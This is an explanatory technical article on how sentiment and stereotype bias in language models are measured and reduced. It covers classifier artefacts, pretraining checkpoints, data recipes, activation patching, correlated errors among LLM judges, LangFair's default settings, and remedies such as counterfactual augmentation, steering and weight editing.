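Wald and Pfahler are cautious about relying on automatic classifiers. Many classifiers treat "poor" as negative and "rich" as positive, and replies often repeat words from the prompt, so some of the large gap between rich and poor people comes from VADER. Classifiers also tend to rate "gay" as very toxic. "Bi", one of the words used for bisexual people, has other meanings, and some replies were about a related group or several groups at once. Wald and Pfahler suggest measuring regard as well as sentiment.

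They also warn that fine-tuning might amplify a bias from pretraining even if the new text doesn't contain it. Their method uses the models instead of scoring the communities' posts directly, so it can't rule this out. The experiment shows that different text produced different gaps, but not that each gap matches what the community wrote.

### When stereotypes appear during pretraining

The largest study of bias across training measures stereotype preference instead of sentiment. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Most came from OLMo 2, whose developers have published the training text and checkpoints from every stage, and Pythia, an older family of open models.

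The researchers used two sets of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In one pair, Italy is "known for being full of" either "lazy people" or "diligent people". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50% means no overall preference. Some stereotypes are flattering or neutral, so a model could have a high score without being more negative about any group.

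In OLMo 2 1B, most of the preference appeared within about the first 7% of pretraining. The table gives the model's CrowS-Pairs scores.

| Training step | Share of pretraining completed | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% |
| 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% |
| 1,907,359 | 100% | 59.7% |
| After post-training | | 59.7% |

The model's general language ability improved quickly over the same period. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model learns stereotypes the same way it learns the rest of language, based on which words occur together.

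Later text may still have an effect. If it comes from much the same mix as the early text, it contains the same associations, so training on it would change the model little. A score of 50% is also not a reliable sign of no bias. Before any training, the model had learned nothing about religion, yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 20.7% of the pairs about religion. Features such as the length or wording of the sentences must have produced that score.

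To test their explanation, Yahia and colleagues measured word associations in samples of the training text. For a group word *u* and a descriptive word *v*, they used pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

Here *P*(*u*, *v*) reflects how often the two words occur within 40 words of each other. The measure is zero if they occur together as often as chance would predict, and rises by one each time that frequency doubles. For each pair of sentences, the researchers subtracted the value for the anti-stereotyped word from the value for the stereotyped one:

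$$\Delta_{\mathrm{PMI}}=\mathrm{PMI}(u,v_{\text{stereo}})-\mathrm{PMI}(u,v_{\text{anti}})$$

For example, if "lazy" occurs near "Italy" four times as often as chance would predict, and "diligent" twice as often, the two values are 2 and 1, and the difference is 1.

They then tested whether the models preferred stereotypes more strongly where this difference was larger, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. They found no such relationship before training, but from step 2,000 onward it was consistently significant in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B and on both sets of sentences. In OLMo 2, it remained fairly stable through post-training. This is better evidence than a correlation in a finished model because it shows the relationship forming as the model learns from the text. It is still a correlation, and another feature of the text could be responsible.

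### Ten seeds and 25 data recipes

Yahia and colleagues also compared models that differ in only one respect. To measure chance variation, they used ten versions of Pythia 410M trained on the same text with different random seeds. To measure the effect of the text, they used 25 models from DataDecide, a public collection, each with a different data recipe. The recipes use different corpora, leave out certain sources, filter for quality or mix two corpora. All 25 have the same architecture, vocabulary size and training settings, and each was trained on 100 billion tokens.

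The table compares how much the bias scores varied in percentage points. All the rows except StereoSet's are from CrowS-Pairs.

| Bias type | Standard deviation, ten seeds | Standard deviation, 25 recipes | Range, ten seeds | Range, 25 recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs overall | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| StereoSet overall | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Race | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Nationality | 2.5 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
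| Religion | 1.7 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| Gender | 1.3 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| Age | 3.9 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 24.2 |
| Physical appearance | 5.9 | 3.9 | 19.4 | 15.3 |

Changing the data recipe moved the scores for race and nationality about as much as changing the seed did, but it had a larger effect on gender and religion. The comparison is rough because the seed models are smaller and come from a different family. The 19-point range for physical appearance is also less dramatic than it looks, because CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs of that type and 14 pairs account for the whole range.

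Removing a source from the training data had small and inconsistent effects. Training on the full Dolma 1.7 corpus gave a CrowS-Pairs score of 56.2%, compared with 56.3% without Reddit and 55.3% without Flan, a collection of instruction examples. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. All these differences are small enough that training with another seed might have reversed them.

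Quality filtering also had mixed effects. Keeping only the top 10% of documents, ranked by one quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. The effect of mixing corpora was similarly hard to predict, as a mixture of 75% DCLM-Baseline and 25% Dolma 1.7 scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than either corpus alone.

The largest drop came from a much stricter filter. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 59.2% on CrowS-Pairs, while those trained on just 3% of it, selected with a classifier associated with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, scored 52.0%. Chance is unlikely to explain this 7-point drop, since scores across the ten seeds differed by at most 3.9 points. On StereoSet, the score fell by only 2 points. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu itself scored 57.2% on CrowS-Pairs, so training on educational text does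 not always give a low score.

Training text could still matter even though the effects are mostly small, because many of the recipes draw on similar web text. Elazar and colleagues found that the sentiment around demographic terms varied little between large corpora, so leaving out Reddit may leave most associations intact.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) changed the associations directly, using small models that take little compute to train. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus about 59% larger. To check that the extra text alone did not cause any effect, they trained a control model on the original corpus plus the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. Jentzsch and Turan's experiment with film reviews had no such control.

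Gender swapping clearly curbed the growth of bias during training, while random duplication reduced bias only slightly. Results were similar across several seeds. The study does not concern sentiment, but it is strong evidence that the balance of gendered text affects how much bias a model learns. It also suggests that a targeted change to the training data can have an effect where a broad change to the mix of sources does not.

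### Activation patching step by step

Yahia and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether post-training changes how a model produces a stereotyped preference. They compared the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B on StereoSet's sentences about gender, race and profession.

They measured the strength of the preference by the log-probability difference, LPD. It is the average log probability of the stereotyped sentence minus that of the anti-stereotyped one, adjusted for length. The method has three steps:

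1. In the clean run, the model processes both sentences normally. The researchers record LPD and the model's internal values at every layer and every token.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the values that represent the group word, such as "Italy". This makes it harder for the model to use the word, so the preference usually weakens.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore the clean values at one place in the model. If the preference returns, that place helps to cause it.

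They express the recovery as a share of what the noise removed:

$$\mathrm{NIE}=\frac{\mathrm{LPD}_{\text{restored}}-\mathrm{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LPD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For gender in the base version of OLMo 2, LPD was 0.241 in the clean run and about 0.145 in the corrupted run. Restoring the group word's values at the first layer raised LPD to about 0.212, recovering 70% of the 0.096 that the noise had removed.

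The noise removed only about 40% of the original preference. Some of the rest may be unrelated to the group, for example if the stereotyped words are more common in English. The noise may also not have fully hidden the group word. Either way, the patching results cover only part of what the bias score measures.

The researchers then put clean values from the base model into the corrupted run of the post-trained model, and did the same in reverse. Values from the other version worked almost as well as the model's own. At the group word in the first layer, the share recovered never differed by more than 0.024. The layers that mattered were also similar in both versions.

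Yahia and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the representations behind the bias. That is probably right for these small models, but the test was not very demanding because post-training had barely changed the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The median similarity between the two versions' weights, where 1 is the maximum, was 0.995 for OLMo 2 and above 0.9999 for Qwen2.5. With models this similar, the exchange would probably work whatever the researchers were testing.

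### Does post-training reduce bias?

Elbouanani and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduces bias, which needs explaining if post-training leaves bias largely intact. The table shows how much post-training changed the strength of the stereotyped preference in Yahia and colleagues' study.

| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% | −2.6% | +14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% | −4.0% | +9.7% |
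| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% | −1.8% | −8.9% |

Only three of the nine changes are clearly different from zero: the gap grew for gender and profession in OLMo 2, and for profession in Qwen2.5. The race gap fell slightly in every model, but by no more than chance could explain.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In the entity audit, the reduction was negligible, and the same groups stayed at the top and bottom. Elbouanani and colleagues also think tuning limits how a model expresses its associations without changing the associations themselves.

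The task could explain the remaining difference. In the audit, the model had to classify a sentence whose wording already determined the answer. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow such requests, so a tuned model may rely more on the wording and less on the country's name. Yahia and colleagues gave no instructions and only compared the probabilities of two sentences. A model could become a fairer classifier without any change in which sentence it assigns the higher probability.

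The measures also differ. The audit's score reflects how consistently a model favours certain names, so it would stay the same if tuning halved the effect of every name. The strength of the effect could therefore have changed by more or less than the score did. The audit also included models of up to about 70 billion parameters, while the patching experiment used models of 1 to 1.5 billion.

Studies of generated text suggest that post-training can change what a model writes. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared how 220 occupations were associated with gender in OLMo 7B's text and in its training corpus, Dolma. In the corpus, only 28 of the occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. The base model's text followed the corpus closely and slightly amplified the shortage of women. Text from the instruction-tuned versions was less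 imbalanced but still associated occupations with the stereotypical gender. However, the base model completed unfinished statements while the tuned versions answered questions, so the prompts may account for some of the change.

Gadhia and Hoyle (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had versions of OLMo 3 from different training stages write stories about people in various occupations. When the prompt did not state the person's gender, each stage of post-training raised the odds of a female character. When the prompt did state it, post-training made stories about men more varied but had a smaller effect on stories about women. Post-training therefore reduced the imbalance in how often characters were male or female, but added one in how varied their stories were.

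These studies of generated text measure how often women appear and how varied their stories are, not how positive the text is. Bai and colleagues' 2022 study did measure sentiment. The same groups scored lowest before and after post-training, though the scores came from a DistilBERT classifier.

A more conclusive test would give the same unfinished sentences to the base and post-trained versions of one model, then measure both the sentiment of the completions and the preference for stereotypes. OLMo 2's checkpoints are public, so the test wouldn't require training a new model.

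## Whether the gap survives a change of classifier

Scoring the same language model output with a different classifier can reverse a sentiment gap between groups. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 complete prompts about men and women from the BOLD dataset. They divided the average sentiment score for women by the average for men. The ratio was 1.03 with VADER, slightly in favour of women, and 0.94 with a DistilBERT classifier, slightly in favour of men.

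GPT-3's text gave larger reversals. The table shows the range of the ratio over four decoding settings.

| Openings | VADER | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| BOLD, from Wikipedia | 1.19 to 1.27 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Simple templates, such as "The woman is the most" | 0.98 to 1.07 | 1.17 to 1.39 |

This comparison is weaker because the paper's footnote links to a version of DistilBERT trained to answer questions. If the researchers used that version, its scores may not measure sentiment at all. Their toxicity results don't have this problem. On GPT-3's continuations of the BOLD openings, the tool Detoxify rated text about women at least 1.6 times as toxic as text about men, while Google's Perspective API rated it about 0.84 times as toxic.

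A new classifier does not always change the conclusion. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) replaced a RoBERTa classifier with VADER, and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. But a classifier's bias distorts a ranking of models much less than it distorts a comparison of demographic groups.

### Four checks on the same texts

To find the source of a gap in one system, a researcher can keep the system's texts and do the following:

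1. Rescore the texts with classifiers of different kinds.
2. Swap only the demographic term in the finished texts and rescore them. Any change in score is the classifier's reaction to the term.
3. Mask the term in every text and rescore. Any gap that remains comes from the other words.
4. Have people rate a sample of the masked texts.

For the first check, Huang and colleagues used Google's sentiment service, a BERT classifier fine-tuned on film reviews, and a simple count of opinion words, which scores a text by the share of those words that are positive. They included the count because it has no entries for countries or names and no learned associations. It is therefore unlikely to share the other two tools' biases. The count classified only 69.6% of a set of film-review sentences correctly, against 92.7% for BERT, but on 100 generated sentences its correlation with human ratings was 0.67,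 not far below Google's 0.75 and BERT's 0.79.

The second check needs a comparison with harmless edits, because models react to almost any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed 14.1%. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. However, they still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

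Those experiments did not involve sentiment, but the same problem applies to sentiment classifiers. The share of texts whose label flips will be above zero even for a classifier with no demographic bias. A signed average is safer because random changes mostly cancel out over many texts.

The researcher has to choose a mask for the third check. *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022) replaced each descriptor in a chatbot's replies with "left-handed" before classifying their style. A real word keeps the sentence natural, unlike a blank or a bracketed label. Any mask should also cover names, pronouns and places that reveal the group.

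People are the best reference if they agree with one another and can't see the group. In Sheng and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw "XYZ" in place of the group had a kappa of 0.60 for sentiment and 0.67 for regard, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is decent but leaves room for error. Researchers can also measure a gap directly from human ratings. Huang and colleagues did this for their model's continuations of "Libya is" and "Iceland is", and found a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.29 between the two sets of ratings. They had only 50 sentences for each country, but two samples of that size from the same distribution would typically differ by less than 0.1, so their model very probably wrote differently about the two countries.

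### A worked example

Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories about people of nationality A and 1,000 about people of nationality B, and a classifier scores each story's sentiment from 0 to 1. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Texts | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stories as written | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| The model's stories, nationality masked | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
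| The training text, nationality masked | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

Masking the nationality reduces the gap from 0.12 to 0.04, so about two thirds of the gap comes from how the classifier scores the nationality word. Most of this effect comes from B, whose score rises by 0.06 when the word is masked.

The remaining 0.04 comes from what the model wrote. The training text has a gap of 0.03 when scored in the same way, so the model's gap is about 1.3 times the corpus gap. The raw gap therefore divides into three parts:

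$$0.12=\underbrace{0.08}_{\text{classifier}}+\underbrace{0.03}_{\text{matched by the training text}}+\underbrace{0.01}_{\text{added by the model}}$$

The model's output and its training text need to be scored in the same way. Someone who compared the output's raw gap of 0.12 with the training text's masked gap of 0.03 would wrongly conclude that the model had quadrupled the bias in its training text.

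The three parts differ in certainty. The 0.08 is fairly precise because it comes from two scores for the same stories, so differences between stories cancel out. The 0.01 comes from different texts, and its standard error is about 0.016 if scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the corpus sample is also 1,000 passages per group. The model may therefore have amplified, copied or reduced the gap. Distinguishing 0.01 from zero would take at least 10,000 texts per group from each source.

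### When the subtraction fails

The calculation assumes that the term shifts the classifier's score by the same amount in every text. Swapping the nationalities in the model's stories tests this assumption.

| Stories | Labelled A | Labelled B | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written about A | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Written about B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Here the label changes the score by 0.08 in both sets of stories, and the stories differ by 0.04 under either label, so the subtraction works. But if the stories about A scored 0.60 instead of 0.54 when labelled B, the label would change their score by only 0.02, against 0.08 for the stories about B. The two sets would then differ by 0.04 under label A and 0.10 under label B, so no single figure would be the classifier's share. This is a realistic worry, because country names tend to affect scores most in neutral sentences. For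 the same reason, the researcher should swap terms in the model's own texts, since an effect measured on templates may not apply to them.

Masking can also remove real meaning. "The neighbours shunned him because he was Muslim" describes prejudice, while the same sentence with "left-handed" reads more like a joke, so a good classifier might fairly score them differently. Masking can also leave clues to the person's group. If a story still mentions a mosque, part of the masked gap may come from how the classifier scores that word, and the subtraction will wrongly attribute that part to the model.

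Rescoring has a different weakness: several classifiers can share a mistake. If three of them learned from the same film reviews to mark down "Afghanistan", a false gap will survive all three. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of language models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes is

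$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Using better or more varied classifiers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. None of this work concerns sentiment, and a word list should share fewer errors with a language model than two language models do with each other. Still, agreement among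 classifiers is weaker evidence than it looks, because combining judges reduces the variation between them but not the biases they share (*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, 2026).

Finally, many developers don't publish their training text. A researcher can substitute another corpus, but then the last step no longer separates the effect of the data from that of the model. For example, the Wikipedia baseline that Maslenkova and colleagues used was not the corpus their models had learned from, so comparing a model with it can't establish whether the model amplified its training data. In the worked example, a researcher without the original corpus could attribute 0.08 to the classifier and 0.04 to the training text and the model together, but couldn't divide the 0.04 between them.

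### A majority vote of three classifiers

In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce dependence on any single classifier by using three. Ten Chinese language models completed openings such as "We are" and "They usually", some of which named one of 240 social groups. Two commercial services, from Aliyun and Baidu, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. The researchers used the majority label, or DeepSeek-V3's label if all three disagreed.

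Text about "them" was more often negative than text about "us" in nearly all the models. Many of the effects were small, with odds ratios between 1.0 and 1.2. Perspective, a toxicity tool that was not part of the vote, also gave text about "them" slightly higher toxicity scores in nearly all the models, which makes it more likely that the text itself differs.

The vote is not fully independent, because DeepSeek-V3 is one of the ten models under study and so helped classify its own output. Its instructions also contained three labelled examples, of which the positive and neutral ones begin with "We" and the negative one begins with "They". These examples could teach the classifier the same association that the study was designed to measure. Swapping "we" and "they" in the finished sentences and rescoring them would show whether they did.

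As a check, three of the researchers labelled 200 random sentences by hand, discussing each one until they agreed. The voted labels matched theirs 83.5% of the time, which leaves 33 errors. The paper doesn't break those errors down by group, so we can't tell whether they favoured one.

| | "We" | "They" |
|---|---|---|
| Negative according to people | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Wrongly labelled negative | 8 | 10 |
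| Negative, but labelled something else | 8 | 7 |
| Negative according to the vote | 20 of 100 | 23 of 100 |

These invented figures contain 33 errors, so agreement is again 83.5%. The vote is almost equally accurate for the two groups, with 16 errors in one and 17 in the other, yet it produces an odds ratio of about 1.2 where no gap exists. An audit must therefore report the direction of the errors for each group as well as their number. It also needs more than 200 sentences, because a difference of three in a hundred could easily arise or vanish by chance. More lopsided errors would be needed to produce the study's larger effects, such as odds ratios above 1.4 for some social categories in one model, so those effects are harder to dismiss.

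*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports lopsided errors in four language models used as judges. The models read answers to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina, and decided which person, if either, each answer picked. Typos, slang spellings and missing punctuation changed judgements from "neither" to one of the two people far more often than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120. These changes were concentrated in questions about religion, disability, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. At realistic levels of noise, the most capable judge, GPT-5.4, changed only about 2% of its decisions, while Llama-3.1-8B changed up to 12%. With a judge that is sensitive to noise, a group whose texts contain more informal spelling could appear to attract more bias than it does.

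### A study that audited its own judges

*Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (Zhou, 2026) tests the judges as well as the models. It measures bias and toxicity, not sentiment, and compares formal Chinese with social media style and with *yinyang*, irony that mocks a view by appearing to endorse it.

The main judge, a language model that scored free-form text, did reasonably well on two public Chinese benchmarks, with F1 scores of 0.796 and 0.761. On 300 of the study's own texts, its scores correlated with Zhou's blind ratings at only 0.656. It tended to overrate the bias in formal texts that argue against a prejudiced view, so Zhou calibrated it before using it in the main analysis.

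A second judge was meant to provide an independent check. When tested on the two benchmarks, it caught only 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmful texts, so Zhou ruled it out as a validator. Without that test, disagreement between the two judges could have looked like evidence that the main result was fragile. A researcher should likewise confirm that a new classifier can recognise sentiment in the relevant kind of text before using it to rescore a sentiment gap.

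Zhou also gives a real example of an overall figure that obscures low agreement on one type of statement. In a separate classification task, three outside annotators labelled 102 statements, and their majority matched the study's reference labels 78.4% of the time. The kappa was 0.911 for formal statements but 0.299 for ironic ones, where agreement was only 52.9%. The models' error rate on the ironic statements in this sample was 28.3% by the reference labels and 52.4% by the annotators' majority. The models still made more errors on ironic text than on formal text under both sets of labels, by 12.7 and 14.1 percentage points.

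### LangFair's default settings

Many developers will measure sentiment bias with a ready-made toolkit, without choosing a classifier. LangFair, an open-source toolkit from CVS Health, takes two lists of responses that differ in the group they mention and returns one number. In an example from LangChain, a user compares responses about men and women using the default settings and gets a "Sentiment Bias" of 0.00099.

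By default, this measure uses VADER as the classifier, targets negative sentiment, and compares the two lists' scores by Wasserstein-1 distance, according to its reference page, CVS Health's *langfair.metrics.counterfactual.metrics.sentimentbias.SentimentBias*.

VADER is a defensible default for race and religion, since it gave every racial and religious group the same score in Demchak and colleagues' test. Its reaction to the term, the 0.08 in the worked example, should then be close to zero. But a low number doesn't rule out a regard gap. And if only negative sentiment is measured, a model could write warmly about one group and flatly about another with little effect on the result.

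VADER's negative scores are low for most text, so even a noticeable difference between groups gives a small distance. The distance also doesn't show which group fared worse. The function compares whole lists, so opposite gaps on two prompts can cancel out unless the user runs each prompt separately.

LangFair can instead compare the shares of texts that score above a threshold (0.5 by default). VADER would give few ordinary responses a negative score that high, so with this setting LangFair could report almost no bias whatever the model wrote.

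The toolkit masks group words by default only for BLEU and ROUGE-L, two measures of word overlap, according to CVS Health's *Semi-Automated Assessment with AutoEval*. Users may also assume that it masks them before scoring sentiment. The lack of masking matters little with VADER, but much more with a trained classifier, such as the RoBERTa model added in version 0.5.1, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of LangFair*. The sentiment function also accepts any classifier that returns a list of scores, so a user can run the first three checks by passing in the original, swapped and masked responses and repeating the comparison with a second classifier.

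## Remedies aimed at the data, the model or the classifier

A remedy can remove only the part of a sentiment gap that comes from the source it targets. In the invented example with a gap of 0.12, the classifier's reaction to the nationality word accounted for 0.08 and the model's stories for 0.04. Better training text could remove at most 0.04 of that gap. Correcting the classifier would remove the 0.08 but leave the model's stories unchanged.

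### Swapping groups in the training text

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each training text with the group changed. Suppose the training data for a sentiment classifier includes the review "The Afghan cook burned the rice", labelled negative. The developer adds "The French cook burned the rice" with the same label, and does the same for every review that mentions either nationality.

| | Negative reviews with "Afghan" | Negative reviews with "French" |
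|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| After | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

If each training example is copied with two nationality words swapped and its label unchanged, neither word helps the classifier predict the label. Pretraining data has no labels, but the swapped copies still even out which words occur near each nationality.

Swapping works badly on factual text. "Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979" becomes a false statement about France, and "She gave birth to a son" becomes "He gave birth to a son". A careful developer would swap only where the group is incidental, as with the cook. But that leaves the sentences about war unchanged, and most of the negative association may come from them. Gupta and colleagues describe a variant that makes each swap only with a certain probability, to keep the text more realistic.

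Changing the data seems to help more when a model is trained from scratch than when it is already pretrained. Gender-swapped text curbed stereotypes in small models trained from scratch, whereas balancing film reviews did little to reduce bias in classifiers built on pretrained models. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly weak result for the already pretrained GPT-2 medium. Augmentation lowered the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype from 65.6% to 63.3% for gender and from 61.6% to 61.4% for race, where 50% means no preference.

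Filtering the training data has mixed effects on stereotypes. It also needs a classifier to select the text to discard, so a biased classifier can pass its bias on to the model. Changing the balance of sentiment in the data will not help if the problem has another cause, such as Arabic place names that are also ordinary words.

### Training a model to equalise sentiment

Huang and colleagues developed what appears to be the first general method for reducing sentiment gaps in the text a language model writes. It has three steps:

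1. They trained a language model in the usual way.
2. They trained a small classifier to predict the sentiment of a text from the model's activations. Google's sentiment service supplied the labels.
3. They continued training the model on passages that contained a country, occupation or name from their lists. Each time, they swapped the word for another from the same list and penalised the model for responding differently.

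The total penalty, or loss, for a passage is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}$$

The first term penalises bad predictions of the next word, as in ordinary training. The number λ sets how much fairness counts. Huang and colleagues tried two versions of the fairness term. If *h*(*x*) is the average of the model's last two layers of activations after the text *x*, *x̃* is the same text with the word swapped, and *f* is the small classifier, then

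$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{embedding}}=1-\cos\big(h(x),h(\tilde{x})\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sentiment}}=1-\cos\big(f(h(x)),f(h(\tilde{x}))\big)$$

The penalty is zero when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1. The embedding version pushes the model to represent "Libya" and "Iceland" alike in every respect. The sentiment version does this only for the features that the small classifier uses, so the model can in principle still distinguish the two countries in other ways.

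They applied the method to one model trained on news and another trained on Wikipedia. Both versions of the method reduced the gaps, usually by more when λ was larger, and the trend was similar with all three sentiment tools. People also rated 50 continuations of each of four openings, before and after training with the sentiment version. The table gives the Wasserstein-1 distance between their ratings.

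| Openings compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a designer, and you" and "You are an accountant, and you" | 0.333 | 0.056 |
| "Libya is" and "Iceland is" | 0.291 | 0.155 |

The remaining gap between designers and accountants could be due to chance, given how few sentences were used, but the one between Libya and Iceland is probably real. Huang and colleagues chose their ten countries because the model wrote especially positive or negative text about them, so the gap between two typical countries would start out smaller.

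Fairness training made the continuations less and less relevant to the opening, but no less fluent. The news model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, was 17.9 before the training and between 17.6 and 17.9 after the sentiment version for occupations.

| λ, sentiment version | Relevant to the opening, occupations | Names the occupation | Relevant to the opening, countries | Names the country |
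|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness training | 17.9% | 9.9% | 33.9% | 23.0% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 6.4% | 33.7% | 21.7% |
| 100 | 10.8% | 4.5% | 29.0% | 19.6% |
| 1,000 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 12.8% |

The embedding version lost more relevance for a similar gain in fairness. With λ at 1,000, its texts about a new job as a sheriff and a new job as a designer were almost the same, and both began "back for a hiring and replication at the SureStart". Ignoring the occupation removes the sentiment gap between occupations, but it also makes the model much less useful.

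### Steering a model while it runs

Most recent methods avoid this kind of retraining, and most of the evidence for them concerns stereotypes, not sentiment. One approach is activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations as it processes text. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, calculated these numbers from 110 questions taken from BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite a stereotype. One asks whether a 58-year-old or a 28-year-old forgot a meeting, and the right answer is that there is not enough information. For each question, they recorded the activations with an unbiased answer and with a biased one, and averaged the differences:

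$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_i^{\text{unbiased}}-a_i^{\text{biased}}\right]$$

A second component, a simple classifier, checks the activations for signs of bias, and the system adds *v* only when the classifier finds them. Llama 3-8B's accuracy on BBQ rose from 71.0% to 90.2% with this check but fell to 62.2% without it.

| Model | BBQ accuracy | Stereotype preference on CrowS-Pairs | Average sentiment | Average regard |
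|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | 48.6% → 74.0% | 70.9% → 69.5% | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.51 → 0.72 |
| Llama 3-8B | 71.0% → 90.2% | 67.8% → 66.8% | 0.76 → 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.2% → 73.4% | 71.5% → 71.1% | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.53 → 0.54 |

The gains on BBQ look better than they are because the bias-detecting classifier was also trained on BBQ questions. Accuracy also rose on a second set of questions in a similar style, so the method does generalize somewhat to questions of this kind. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of two sentences, stereotype preference fell by no more than 1.5 points in any of the six models.

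The sentiment and regard figures are averages over all groups, so both would improve if a model's output became more positive about everyone, even if the gap between groups stayed the same. In Llama 3-8B, sentiment fell while regard rose, so whether steering seems to have helped depends on the measure used.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) has a more careful design and tests sentiment classification directly. The remedy is meant to make a model give a sentence the same label in African American English and in standard English. The researchers used 7,000 sentence pairs to find the steering direction, 1,000 others to choose the steering strength, and another 2,000 for the test, so they tested the remedy only on sentences they hadn't used to build it.

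### Editing the model's weights

BiasEdit, the method that Xu, Xu and colleagues introduced, changes a small part of the model permanently. Small additional networks learn which changes to make to the weights. They train on triples such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" completed with "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) or "fish" (nonsense). If *P* gives the edited model's probabilities and *P*₀ the original's, the loss is

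$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{stereo}}\,\|\,P_{\text{anti}})+\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{anti}}\,\|\,P_{\text{stereo}})+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{0,\text{nonsense}}\,\|\,P_{\text{nonsense}})$$

KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first two terms pull "soft" and "determined" together, and the third discourages any change in how the model treats "fish".

In Llama 3-8B, editing reduced the preference for gender stereotypes from 72.3% to 49.2%, very close to the ideal of 50%. But the share of comparisons in which the model ranked a meaningful sentence above nonsense also fell, from 95.8% to 82.4%, and its score on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on general ability as little to none, which seems to understate the losses in this model.

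Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested BiasEdit and three other remedies independently on ten models with up to 7 billion parameters. Two of the remedies remove a "bias direction" from the activations. If *v* is that direction, with length 1, the new activations are

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Each run targeted one kind of bias: gender, race, religion or profession. The table gives the share of runs in which the preference for the targeted stereotypes fell at all.

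| Remedy | Runs in which the preference fell |
|---|---|
| Editing weights with BiasEdit | 72.5% |
| Adding an instruction to the prompt | 45.0% |
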